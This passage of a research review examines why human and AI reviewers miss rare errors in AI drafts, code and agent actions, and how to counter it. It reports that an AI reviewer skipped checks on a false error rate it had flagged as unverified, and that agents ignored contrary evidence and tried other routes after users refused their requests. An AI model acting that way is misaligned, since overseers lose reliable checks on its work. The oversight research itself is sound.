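The AI's objections might be less useful at low prevalence because a larger share of them would be wrong. The AI in these experiments has a d′ of 2.2 and a criterion of 0.5, so it detects 73% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Suppose the observer has the same d′, follows the ideal observer's rule while weighing misses and false alarms equally, and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. When the AI objects that the observer has missed a bad case, it would be right about 68% of the time at 50% prevalence but only 41% at 10%.

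But discounting poor advice cannot by itself make people do worse than they would with no advice, because observers who ignored every objection would do exactly as well as before. For the AI to have harmed their performance at 10% prevalence, they must have accepted too many bad objections or made their initial decisions less carefully because they expected the AI to correct them. The earlier experiments are therefore at least as much evidence of over-reliance on the AI at low prevalence as of under-reliance.

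### Automated aids in baggage screening

Baggage screeners may use software that marks possible weapons on an X-ray. In a small 2026 experiment with subway X-ray images, adding a person to such software helped less as the software became more reliable. One explanation is that people relied on the better software and searched less.

However, the benefit of adding a person would shrink as the aid improved, even if people searched just as carefully. If an aid misses 30% of weapons and a person finds half of those, the person raises detection by 15 percentage points. If the aid misses only 4% and the person still finds half, the gain is two points. A smaller gain is evidence of reduced searching only if the person also finds a smaller share of the weapons that the aid misses.

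That share is hard to measure in a small experiment. The subway experiment had six participants per group and a prevalence of 30%. If each participant in such an experiment examined 200 images with an aid that caught 95% of the weapons, the aid would miss three weapons per person, or 18 for the group of six. With the same aid and a prevalence of 1%, a professional screener would have to examine 10,000 bags to encounter five weapons the aid had missed.

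## Can people find the few errors in mostly correct AI drafts and actions?

In several recent experiments, people who checked an AI's work missed about half or more of its errors, even though at least a quarter of the items contained an error. They might miss a larger share if errors were rarer. Hardly any research has tested this with drafts or code, so the case for it rests largely on a mathematical model and evidence from other kinds of work.

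Checking a draft differs from searching a bag for a knife because errors in a draft have no particular look. A letter with the wrong dose of a drug reads just as well as one with the right dose, and the reviewer may have to open the patient's record to tell them apart. Omitted information doesn't appear in the draft at all. A reviewer can therefore read every word and still miss either kind of error.

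*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the factual errors the experimenters had planted, and about the same share of omissions.

Errors in real drafts are not always rare. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write their consultation notes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes. But about half considered the errors insignificant or minor, so dangerous errors may still be rare. The survey also excludes errors that the doctors never noticed.

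### How long is a draft worth checking?

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a mathematical model to work out how long a sensible person should check an AI draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time to find an error. If κ is 5 minutes, the chance of finding the error is 63% after 5 minutes and 86% after 10. Koopman used the same formula in 1946, in research for the US Navy, to describe a search by someone who doesn't know where to look.

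The model needs three more quantities. The share of drafts that contain an error is q. Repairing an error that the checker finds takes R minutes, and an error that escapes costs c minutes later on. (This c is a cost, not the criterion of signal detection theory.)

After V minutes, one more minute of checking will find an error with a probability of roughly (q/κ) × e^(−V/κ). Finding it saves c − R minutes. The checker should stop when another minute of checking saves only a minute:

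(q/κ) × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If the error rate is below q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time it takes, so the checker should approve the draft unchecked. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors missed | Errors that escape in 1,000 drafts |
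|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 2.8% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 |

The checker in the model misses five times as large a share of the errors when the error rate is 2% as when it is 10%, only because looking for them is less worthwhile. This low-prevalence effect doesn't require boredom, hasty key presses or failures of perception. The number of missed errors stays the same until the error rate falls below 0.85%, so down to that point a better AI saves the checker time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

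In the 2005 baggage experiment, volunteers' miss rate only about doubled when prevalence fell from 10% to 1%, while the model's rises tenfold. If people check drafts the way those volunteers searched bags, fewer errors will get past them as AI becomes more accurate, but if they behave like the checker in the model, they will mostly just approve drafts faster.

In the model, being too trusting is also worse than being too cautious. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error but the checker believes that only 1% do. The checker saves about 12 minutes per draft but misses ten times as many errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A checker who believes that the error rate is 10% when it is really 1% loses only about 7 minutes per draft. People seem to learn prevalence slowly from experience, so a checker could easily trust an AI too much after a software update makes it less accurate.

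Reviewers can't know that a draft is safe to approve unchecked until someone has measured the error rate. Lijo calculates that they would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%.

### Where the model fails

The model assumes that a draft has at most one important error, that repairs always work, and that checkers raise no false alarms and decide in advance how long to check. If checkers instead stop as soon as they find an error, the share of drafts with an escaped error is no longer quite constant. Lijo calculates that this share is 0.60% when the AI makes errors in 30% of drafts and 0.84% when it makes them in 2%, so slightly more errors get through when the AI is better.

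The formula for finding an error may also be wrong. It implies that a checker can never be finished, which fits searching for a subtle flaw in an argument better than comparing nine numbers with a source. With other formulas, the number of missed errors changes with the error rate. But with any of these formulas, believing that errors are rarer never makes it worthwhile to check longer, so people who believe this find the same share of the errors or a smaller one.

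Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that checkers care about all the time an escaped error wastes, since it is often someone else's time. If a checker acts as though an error wastes 60 minutes instead of 600, q† rises from 0.85% to 10%, and they would approve every draft unread even if one in ten contained an error. This would save as much of the checker's own time as possible, though an organisation could see it as carelessness.

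### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs written by another AI. Each brief gave nine figures from three companies' financial filings. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time and needed nine lookups to check a whole brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full 27-minute check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

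The reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it checked nothing in about three quarters of briefs at 2% and every line at 10% and above. Almost no reviews were partial, although the model predicts that checking decreases gradually.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%. When it knew the true rate, the reviewer missed no errors. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the briefs, and nine of the 40 (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

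The reviewer corrected every error for which it had looked up the relevant line, so all its misses came from not looking rather than from requiring stronger evidence before reporting an error. In the two-threshold model of visual search, this means only the quitting threshold had changed.

With this all-or-nothing checking, improving the AI that wrote the drafts would save a lot of checking but make the finished briefs less accurate. At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer would check everything and no errors would escape. At 2%, it would leave three quarters of the briefs unchecked, and about 1.5% of all briefs would go out with an error. The 1.5% is a calculation, because none of the briefs in the 2% condition happened to contain an error.

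The experiment tested one AI model whose instructions stated explicit costs, so it is not direct evidence about people. Few human reviewers have ever been told how much a missed error costs.

### People who monitor reliable automation

Long before AI could write drafts, psychologists found that people monitor reliable machines less well, a problem researchers call automation-induced complacency. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do several flight-simulation tasks while an automated system checked for engine faults. The volunteers missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This difference did not appear when monitoring was their only task. In 2007, Bailey and Scerbo reported that people monitored an automated system less well when it was more reliable.

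The 1993 result is about consistency more than rarity. The 2007 result is closer to the low-prevalence effect, because a more reliable system fails less often.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this research to AI agents. They point out that people who use an agent have to do their own work while supervising the agent. Research from 1993 found complacency under similar conditions. They argue for better design but report no experiment of their own.

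In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua randomly gave 181 professional recruiters advice from a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which kind they had. Each recruiter reviewed 44 CVs for a job that required mathematical ability. The applicants' scores on a mathematics test determined the right answers.

Recruiters with a weaker AI spent more time on each CV, followed its advice less automatically and judged applicants more accurately than recruiters with a better AI. Most of the difference came from the more experienced recruiters, so experience didn't protect them from relying too much on a good AI.

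Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model in which people can either accept the AI's advice or check it, which always gives them the right answer. Suppose they check only when the AI has less than a 90% chance of being right. If its chance is 85%, they check and are always right. If its chance is 95%, they accept the advice and are wrong one time in 20. A better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions, as with Lijo's AI reviewer, when people stop checking altogether instead of checking a little less.

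The experiment shows that people can respond this way, but it involved advice about CVs rather than finished drafts. The recruiters also knew from the start how good their AI was, while most people who review AI drafts have to work that out from the errors they happen to find.

### Code that passes its tests

The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the supplied tests fail in two, and passed the tests despite a silent defect in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%) for which the study has results.

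Most of them did try to check. The study traced how each of the other 43 attempts went wrong.

| What happened | Defects left in place |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Participant did a general check, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

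In 34 of the 43 cases, participants produced no evidence that could have revealed the defect. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running it more times would not reveal this unless one of the runs included a refund. In Lijo's model every extra minute of checking helps, but time spent on tests that can't reveal the defect does not help find it.

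Time still seemed to matter. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants rarely knew they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. After three tasks, they learned how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, but their confidence barely changed. The feedback, practice or both may have helped them resolve more defects.

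The study shows that people can miss most of the silent errors even when errors are common. It did not test rare errors, because four of the six tasks began with faulty code.

### Reading what an agent did

Agents often provide a trace, a record of the steps they took. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could use traces to find a web-browsing agent's errors. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

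In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Participants and the agent together got this wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared summaries of the trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried out every step correctly.

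The researchers built the list into a new interface for the third study, in which half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the whole difference came from two correct answers they rejected with the old one. The new interface made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. These numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that the new interface helped people catch more errors.

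A trace often contains the information a reviewer needs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI analyse the records of 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, though the agents usually ignored it. The study did not test whether people would notice that evidence, and they would have to read far more than the final answer to find it.

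### Approving an agent's actions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9% of all requests. People may also reject plans more often because plans contain more to disagree with. Measuring whether people notice dangerous requests requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

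Anthropic tested whether people catch a rare dangerous command by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a normal request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check called auto mode, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Tester refused the command | Tester approved it | Total |
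|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which is another example of shared difficulty. If people had reviewed only the commands that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped at most six of the 116 remaining dangerous ones, and perhaps fewer because dangerous commands would have been rarer.

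Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after at least 50 other requests. The drop could be a vigilance decrement or a low-prevalence effect that grew as testers saw more harmless requests, and the experiment does not separate the two.

Anthropic published these results in support of its own product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Still, they refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and people working on their own files would have to refuse nearly four times as many to catch even half.

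Surveys suggest that many developers don't check AI agents' actions carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code also said that they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This was more common among developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). The difference doesn't mean that knowing about the risk makes people careless, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. But it suggests that a general warning would achieve little.

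Some approval requests also give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks the same whether the script is harmless or deletes a folder. In signal detection terms, the reviewer's d′ for such a request is close to zero, and paying more attention to the request itself would not help.

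Approvals also don't reliably show what people think of an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish a job rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. People who find that refusing achieves little may eventually stop refusing.

### Do reviewers relax as they get used to an AI?

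Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for such a change among people who review code submitted by agents in public software projects. They followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviews to the last.

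Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the pattern. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more code but inspected it just as closely.

That argument is unconvincing because better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, and all four of the main agents received updates during the period. The agents' code did not get shorter, but it could still have contained fewer errors. Even at the end, reviewers approved well under half of what they saw, so they were not approving everything automatically. To show that reviewers had become careless, researchers would have to count the errors in the approved code.

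### Has anyone varied how common the errors are?

None of these studies of drafts, code and agents gave groups the same work with different error rates. Dell'Acqua's experiment comes closest, but its recruiters received advice about CVs. Two email experiments varied how common malicious messages were and got conflicting results, but their participants weren't checking an AI's work.

Comparing the studies shows no simple relationship between how common errors are and how often people catch them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. About a quarter of the ratings contained a planted error. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

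| Work that people checked | Share with an error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Code from an agent, with silent defects | Two thirds (half of these silent) | 39% of the silent ones |
| Answers from a web-browsing agent | Half | 54% |
| AI ratings of teaching videos | A quarter | 44% |
| Requests to run a command | One per session | 14% |

The last row has the rarest errors and by far the lowest share caught, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. But approving a command takes a second or two and testing a program takes minutes, so the difference in the share caught could have nothing to do with rarity.

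Writers on AI oversight often treat the question as settled. For example, Naito (2026) draws on earlier research to state in *Flow-by-Flow* that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. It is plausible that people check drafts less when errors are rare, given the recruiters' behaviour and the logic of Lijo's model. There is also some evidence that less checking leads to more misses in written work. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. However, they had less time because of a rule, not because bad applications had become rare.

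Visual search experiments are a better guide to the direction of the effect in draft review than to its size. Volunteers searching baggage images for a rare knife can do little except look longer or report a knife on weaker evidence. Someone reviewing a draft can skip the source entirely, which could make the effect of rarity larger than in a laboratory search. But a reviewer who always compares every number with its source should catch a wrong one however rare it is.

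A change to Anthropic's experiment could test this directly. Every tester would answer the same number of requests before the dangerous command that is scored, but some would already have seen several other dangerous commands and others none. Any difference in how often the two groups refused the scored command would then come from how common dangerous commands had been, because both groups would have been working for equally long.

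## What helps reviewers catch rare errors?

Reviewers find more rare targets when someone plants known ones in their work, though mostly targets that resemble the planted ones. Many other remedies mainly make people more willing to report a target, so they catch more but also raise more false alarms. Some plausible ideas mostly fail. Showing volunteers which parts of a display they had not yet looked at helped in only one of the four experiments in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, and sometimes made their performance worse.

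### The price of a looser criterion

As reviewers loosen their criterion, each extra target they catch comes with more false alarms. The table shows this for an observer with a d′ of 2.5 who examines 1,000 items, ten of which are targets. The criterion starts at the ideal value for 1% prevalence, then moves to the ideal values for 10% and 50%.

| Change in criterion | Extra targets found | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra target |
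|---|---|---|---|
| From 1.84 to 0.88 | 3.7 | 15 | 4 |
| From 0.88 to 0 | 2.5 | 88 | 35 |

The number of false alarms per extra target found also rises as targets become rarer. In a cleared pile with a prevalence of 0.11%, the same two changes would add about 39 and 320 false alarms per extra target. That could be acceptable if a false alarm means looking up one figure, but not if it means calling a healthy patient back to hospital. A remedy that raises d′ avoids this trade-off because people can find more targets without more false alarms.

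Becker and colleagues describe a method that removes the criterion for deciding whether a target is present. Taylor and colleagues asked volunteers to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of judging whether there was one. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but volunteers picked an item in every display. When Gillies and Kosovicheva also asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back.

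### Planted targets

Many airports use threat image projection, software that occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the weapon learns immediately that it was not real. The added images make targets more common and give screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports also use the software to measure how well their screeners detect threats. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

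There is little public evidence about how much threat image projection improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted it, compared with those that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But performance data are classified, and airports that adopt the system may differ in other ways. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger also warn that the artificial look of some projected weapons could make the system less effective.

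In the first laboratory experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched 250 displays for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. The researchers then added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered through the task with a T in every one, or in a single block with a T in half. Both arrangements improved detection of the real targets by similar amounts. The scattered displays raised overall prevalence from 10% to 25% and increased the number of displays by a fifth. Students also searched target-free displays about 8% longer.

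A later experiment with 81 students had two rare targets, T and O. One letter appeared in 80% of the planted displays and the other in 20%.

| Real targets found | Without planted targets | With planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in 80% of planted displays | 71% | 79% |
| Letter in 20% of planted displays | 67% | 70% |

The second improvement was not statistically significant. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the planted displays. Students who received no feedback on the planted displays still improved at finding the more common letter. The main benefit therefore seems to come from encountering more targets of the same kind.

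The eye-tracking results suggest that planted targets made the students better at detecting targets, rather than just more willing to report them. With planted targets, the share of real targets that students missed without ever looking at them fell from 18% to 13%. A looser criterion for reporting targets cannot explain that drop, because it affects only how students judge what they have already seen. False alarms also stayed below 2%, but that alone is weak evidence, because when false alarms are so rare, a slightly looser criterion could add hits without visibly adding false alarms.

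Planted targets need not be exact copies of the real ones. Chen and Howe (2016) recount in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that volunteers in the 2007 baggage experiments by Wolfe and colleagues found more rare tools when a different tool appeared often. But a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. If the same is true of AI drafts, planting wrong dates would help reviewers find wrong numbers more than it would help them find invented quotations. An organisation also cannot plant kinds of error it has not thought of.

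Planting targets adds more work the more common they need to become. If one item in 1,000 is a real target, raising prevalence to 10% takes about 110 planted targets per 1,000 items, or 11% more work. Raising it to 50% takes nearly 1,000 and doubles the work. Before the draft goes out, someone must also remove every planted error that the reviewer missed.

### Planted targets instead of a second reader

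Breast screening programmes that use two readers could switch to one and use the half of their reading time this saves on planted cancers. Chen and Howe tested this idea with volunteers, mostly students, who searched simple images for a target that appeared in 4% of them. Under double screening, two people examined every image and a third settled disagreements. Under the alternative, one person examined each image, and planted targets, called catch trials, raised prevalence to 44%. Other volunteers then reviewed anything the first person flagged on a real image. Everyone knew about the catch trials, as radiologists would have to.

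| Odds that the result was higher with catch trials | Search for a letter T | Search for a blurred disk resembling a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Share of targets found | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| False alarm rate | 6 to 1 | Over 1,000 to 1 |
| Discriminability (d′) | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

In the search for disks, false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and there was no sign of a higher d′. Chen and Howe concluded that the method was not worth testing in a clinic.

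The experiments were small, with seven pairs of initial readers in each, and they don't show that planted targets are useless. One reader with catch trials probably found more targets than two readers without them, but the extra detections came mostly from a looser criterion for reporting a target. The letter searches by Becker and colleagues had a better result, perhaps because a T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it. Planted targets can direct people's attention to the right features, but people still have to distinguish targets from harmless items that closely resemble them.

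### Short blocks of common targets

In the 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues also tried concentrating the extra targets in short blocks. According to Chen and Howe, volunteers searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. At ten points along the way, they searched a block of 40 bags, half of which held a target, and learned after each bag whether they had been right. They then missed rare targets at no higher a rate than common ones. False alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same, as expected if the blocks taught people a looser criterion that they kept using afterwards.

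Later tests of the same method on cytologists and newly trained airport screeners also found a higher d′. Chen and Howe suggest that the blocks improve d′ only in tasks where rarity had lowered it.

The blocks added 400 bags to a task of 1,000 bags that held only 20 real targets. If the blocks closed the 26-point gap in miss rates that the same paper found between 2% and 50% prevalence, the 400 extra bags led to about five more detections. The benefit also fades within a few dozen items, so one training session at the start of a shift would probably achieve little. Scattering the planted targets avoids that problem and lets an employer see how performance changes over a day.

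### Feedback that emphasises misses

Reviewers usually learn about their false alarms but not their misses, which may make them too reluctant to flag errors. In a letter-search experiment, Schwark and colleagues gave volunteers false feedback on 20% of the displays without a target, telling them they had missed one. The volunteers then missed fewer real targets but made more false alarms. They also earned and lost points, which may have contributed to these changes.

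In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar's team removed the points. Sixty volunteers, in three groups of 20, searched 500 mammograms at 4% prevalence. After each block, one group read that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people miss 20%, regardless of their real results. This group missed fewer cancers than volunteers without feedback (by 1.6 standard deviations) but made more false alarms (by 1.3). Discriminability did not change reliably. Telling another group that they were doing better than average had no effect on their errors.

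The experiment shows that the feedback reduced misses. Caruso and colleagues call this a reversal of the low-prevalence effect, but every volunteer worked at 4% prevalence, so the experiment can't show whether people became better at finding rare targets than common ones.

Kunar's team then tried to prevent the extra false alarms by telling a new group that both their misses and their false alarms were worse than average. False alarms rose anyway and misses did not clearly fall, so people evidently can't reduce both kinds of error just because they are told to.

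False feedback is a poor policy for an employer, because staff would eventually discover it and might then distrust accurate feedback too. Planted targets are an honest alternative, since they let reviewers see their real misses.

Explaining why the work matters takes little effort and may help a little. In the same series of experiments, 20 volunteers who read a passage about the dangers of misdiagnosis missed fewer cancers than 20 who read a neutral one. They used a looser criterion for reporting cancer but did not make measurably more false alarms. Signing a pledge to search carefully helped volunteers find letters but not cancers. Each experiment lasted a single session, so it is unclear whether such a message would still work after a year of daily reading.

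### Rewards for rare targets

The ideal observer's rule implies that people should loosen their criterion if finding a target earns a larger reward. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) tested this in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, using three targets that appeared in 35%, 10% and 5% of displays. Thirty-six volunteers earned one point for the common target, two for the middle one and seven for the rare one, provided they answered within a second. Another 36 earned two points for any target.

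Making rare targets worth more points reduced the low-prevalence effect but did not remove it. The rare target appeared one-seventh as often as the common one and was worth seven times as many points, so both were worth the same total over the task. People still missed the rare target more often, which suggests that experience of its rarity influenced them more than the reward did. The gap in misses between the two targets, measured as an odds ratio, was about 1.8 times as large in the group for which all targets were worth the same. That comparison between groups was exploratory, and earlier studies of whether rewards help have had conflicting results.

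Rewards would be hard to use when reviewers almost never find an error. A reviewer who encounters one error a month might earn only one bonus a month, and a bonus for every flag would encourage false alarms. Employers could instead pay reviewers for catching planted errors and deduct money for false alarms.

### A field test on medical images

Epping and colleagues tested a change in feedback on DiagnosUs, an online platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants classified white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. A third of the images had known answers, which participants saw after responding, and either 20% or 50% of these images showed cancerous cells, depending on the condition. The other two thirds were the images that needed labels, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells in every condition.

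When 20% of the cells in the feedback images were cancerous, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. With 50%, they missed fewer and wrongly flagged more, so the two error rates were much closer. This is good evidence that an organisation can change reviewers' criteria for flagging without changing the real work. However, participants' prizes depended only on the images with known answers, so rewards as well as expectations may have led those in the 50% condition to flag more cells.

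Some participants gave a probability that the cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. The researchers could then correct, or recalibrate, those probabilities. If p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one, the formula is:

ln[f/(1−f)] = α ln[p/(1−p)] + β

The researchers used the images with known answers to estimate α, which makes judgements more or less extreme, and β, which shifts them all up or down. They recalibrated each person's answers, averaged those of nine people for each image, and then recalibrated the averages. The following results come from the condition with 20% prevalence in the feedback images and count any probability above 50% as a report of cancer.

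| Labels | Cancerous cells missed | Healthy cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One person, before recalibration | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | About 60% | About 3% |
| Nine people's yes-or-no votes | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually | About 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually and as a group | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting individual answers increased misses because an accurate probability for a doubtful cell is often below 50% when cancer is uncommon. Averaging then made the group underconfident. If nine people each think a cell is 40% likely to be cancerous, their combined evidence may support a probability well above 40%. In one set of labels, about 75% of the images the group rated between 29% and 43% were cancerous. The second correction raised those ratings.

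The second correction improves the criterion, but it doesn't change the ranking of the images, so it cannot help anyone distinguish cancerous cells from healthy ones. Combining nine people's judgements does improve discriminability. The error rates in the table give a d′ of about 1.5 for one person and 3.2 for the group with both corrections. An organisation could use the same approach with AI drafts by asking reviewers how likely each draft is to contain an error, then choosing the threshold itself. It would need enough drafts with known answers to fit the formula, and nobody has shown that the method works when errors are much rarer than 20%.

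### Second readers

A second reader can catch what the first one misses, but less often if both have learned that targets are rare. Suppose two readers are ideal observers, each with a d′ of 2.5, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. At 50% prevalence, 1% of targets get past both readers, but at 1% prevalence, 52% do. Their misses will overlap even more if they find the same targets difficult.

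Experiments disagree about how much a second reader helps. Chen and Howe report that in the 2007 baggage experiments, when one volunteer missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. But Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Kunar's team in which pairs missed significantly fewer cancers in mammograms than single readers did. Both findings could be right if a second reader reduces misses somewhat at every prevalence but leaves much of the difference in miss rates between rare and common targets.

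The rule for combining reviewers' answers also matters. Majority voting did not help the students who missed 51% of cancerous cells at 10% prevalence. If a flag from any one of three students had been enough to classify a cell as cancerous, and their errors were unrelated, the group would have missed only 13% but raised up to three times as many false alarms. This rule is therefore another way of loosening the criterion.

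Giving the two readers different work may be better. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe research by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different type than when everyone searched for all types. Similarly, when two people check an AI-written report, one could compare the figures with their sources while the other checks the quotations. Another option is to plant targets in only one reader's list, so that the two don't both expect targets to be rare.

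Reviewers can also give an independent opinion by recording their judgement before they see the AI's. In Kunar's mammogram experiment, this reduced misses without adding false alarms. It also leaves a record of what people miss unaided. But reviewers have to search every item in full, so the method saves little time. It also doesn't suit confirmation review, where the reviewer starts from the AI's draft.

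### Breaks and easier checking

The CO-OPS trial gives little reason to expect that shorter batches or extra breaks will reduce misses when reviewers set their own pace. These changes are more likely to help when a conveyor belt or a stream of alerts sets the pace.

Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets could show when a person's performance dips and a break is due. But to reliably notice a fall in detection from 80% to 60%, an employer would need about 80 planted targets before the fall and 80 after it. The method could show that a whole team does worse in its fourth hour, but could rarely show that one person did worse on a particular afternoon.

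Making errors quicker to find is more promising for AI drafts. In Lijo's checking model, at an error rate of 2%, reducing the average time to find an error from five minutes to one cuts the share of errors missed from 42% to 8.5%, and the best checking time from 4.3 minutes to 2.5. Linking each figure to the exact line of its source could make errors quicker to find, because a wrong figure would be easier to recognise and less tedious to check. A display that only makes the AI's work look well organised could make reviewers more confident without helping them find errors.

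### Checking what the AI has cleared

None of these remedies helps with items that no person reads. An organisation can find out how many errors an AI leaves in its cleared pile by having people check a random sample. If the true error rate is q, a sample of n items contains no errors with a probability of (1−q)^n. Setting that to 5% gives the number of clean items needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q:

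n = ln(0.05) / ln(1−q) ≈ 3/q

In the earlier example of a cleared pile with 0.11% prevalence, n is about 2,700. Checking that many items at 100 an hour takes 27 hours.

An AI's error rate has to be well below the limit for it to pass this test reliably. If the rate is exactly 0.11%, the sample will contain three errors on average and have only a 5% chance of containing none. If the rate is 0.02%, that chance is still only 58%.

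The calculation also assumes that the people checking the sample never miss an error. If they miss half, finding none in 2,700 items shows only that the error rate is below about 0.22%, and they would have to check 5,400 to show that it is below 0.11%. They are likely to miss many, because errors are extremely rare in a random sample of cleared items. Planting 100 known errors in the sample would measure their miss rate to within about ten percentage points and raise prevalence to nearly 4%.

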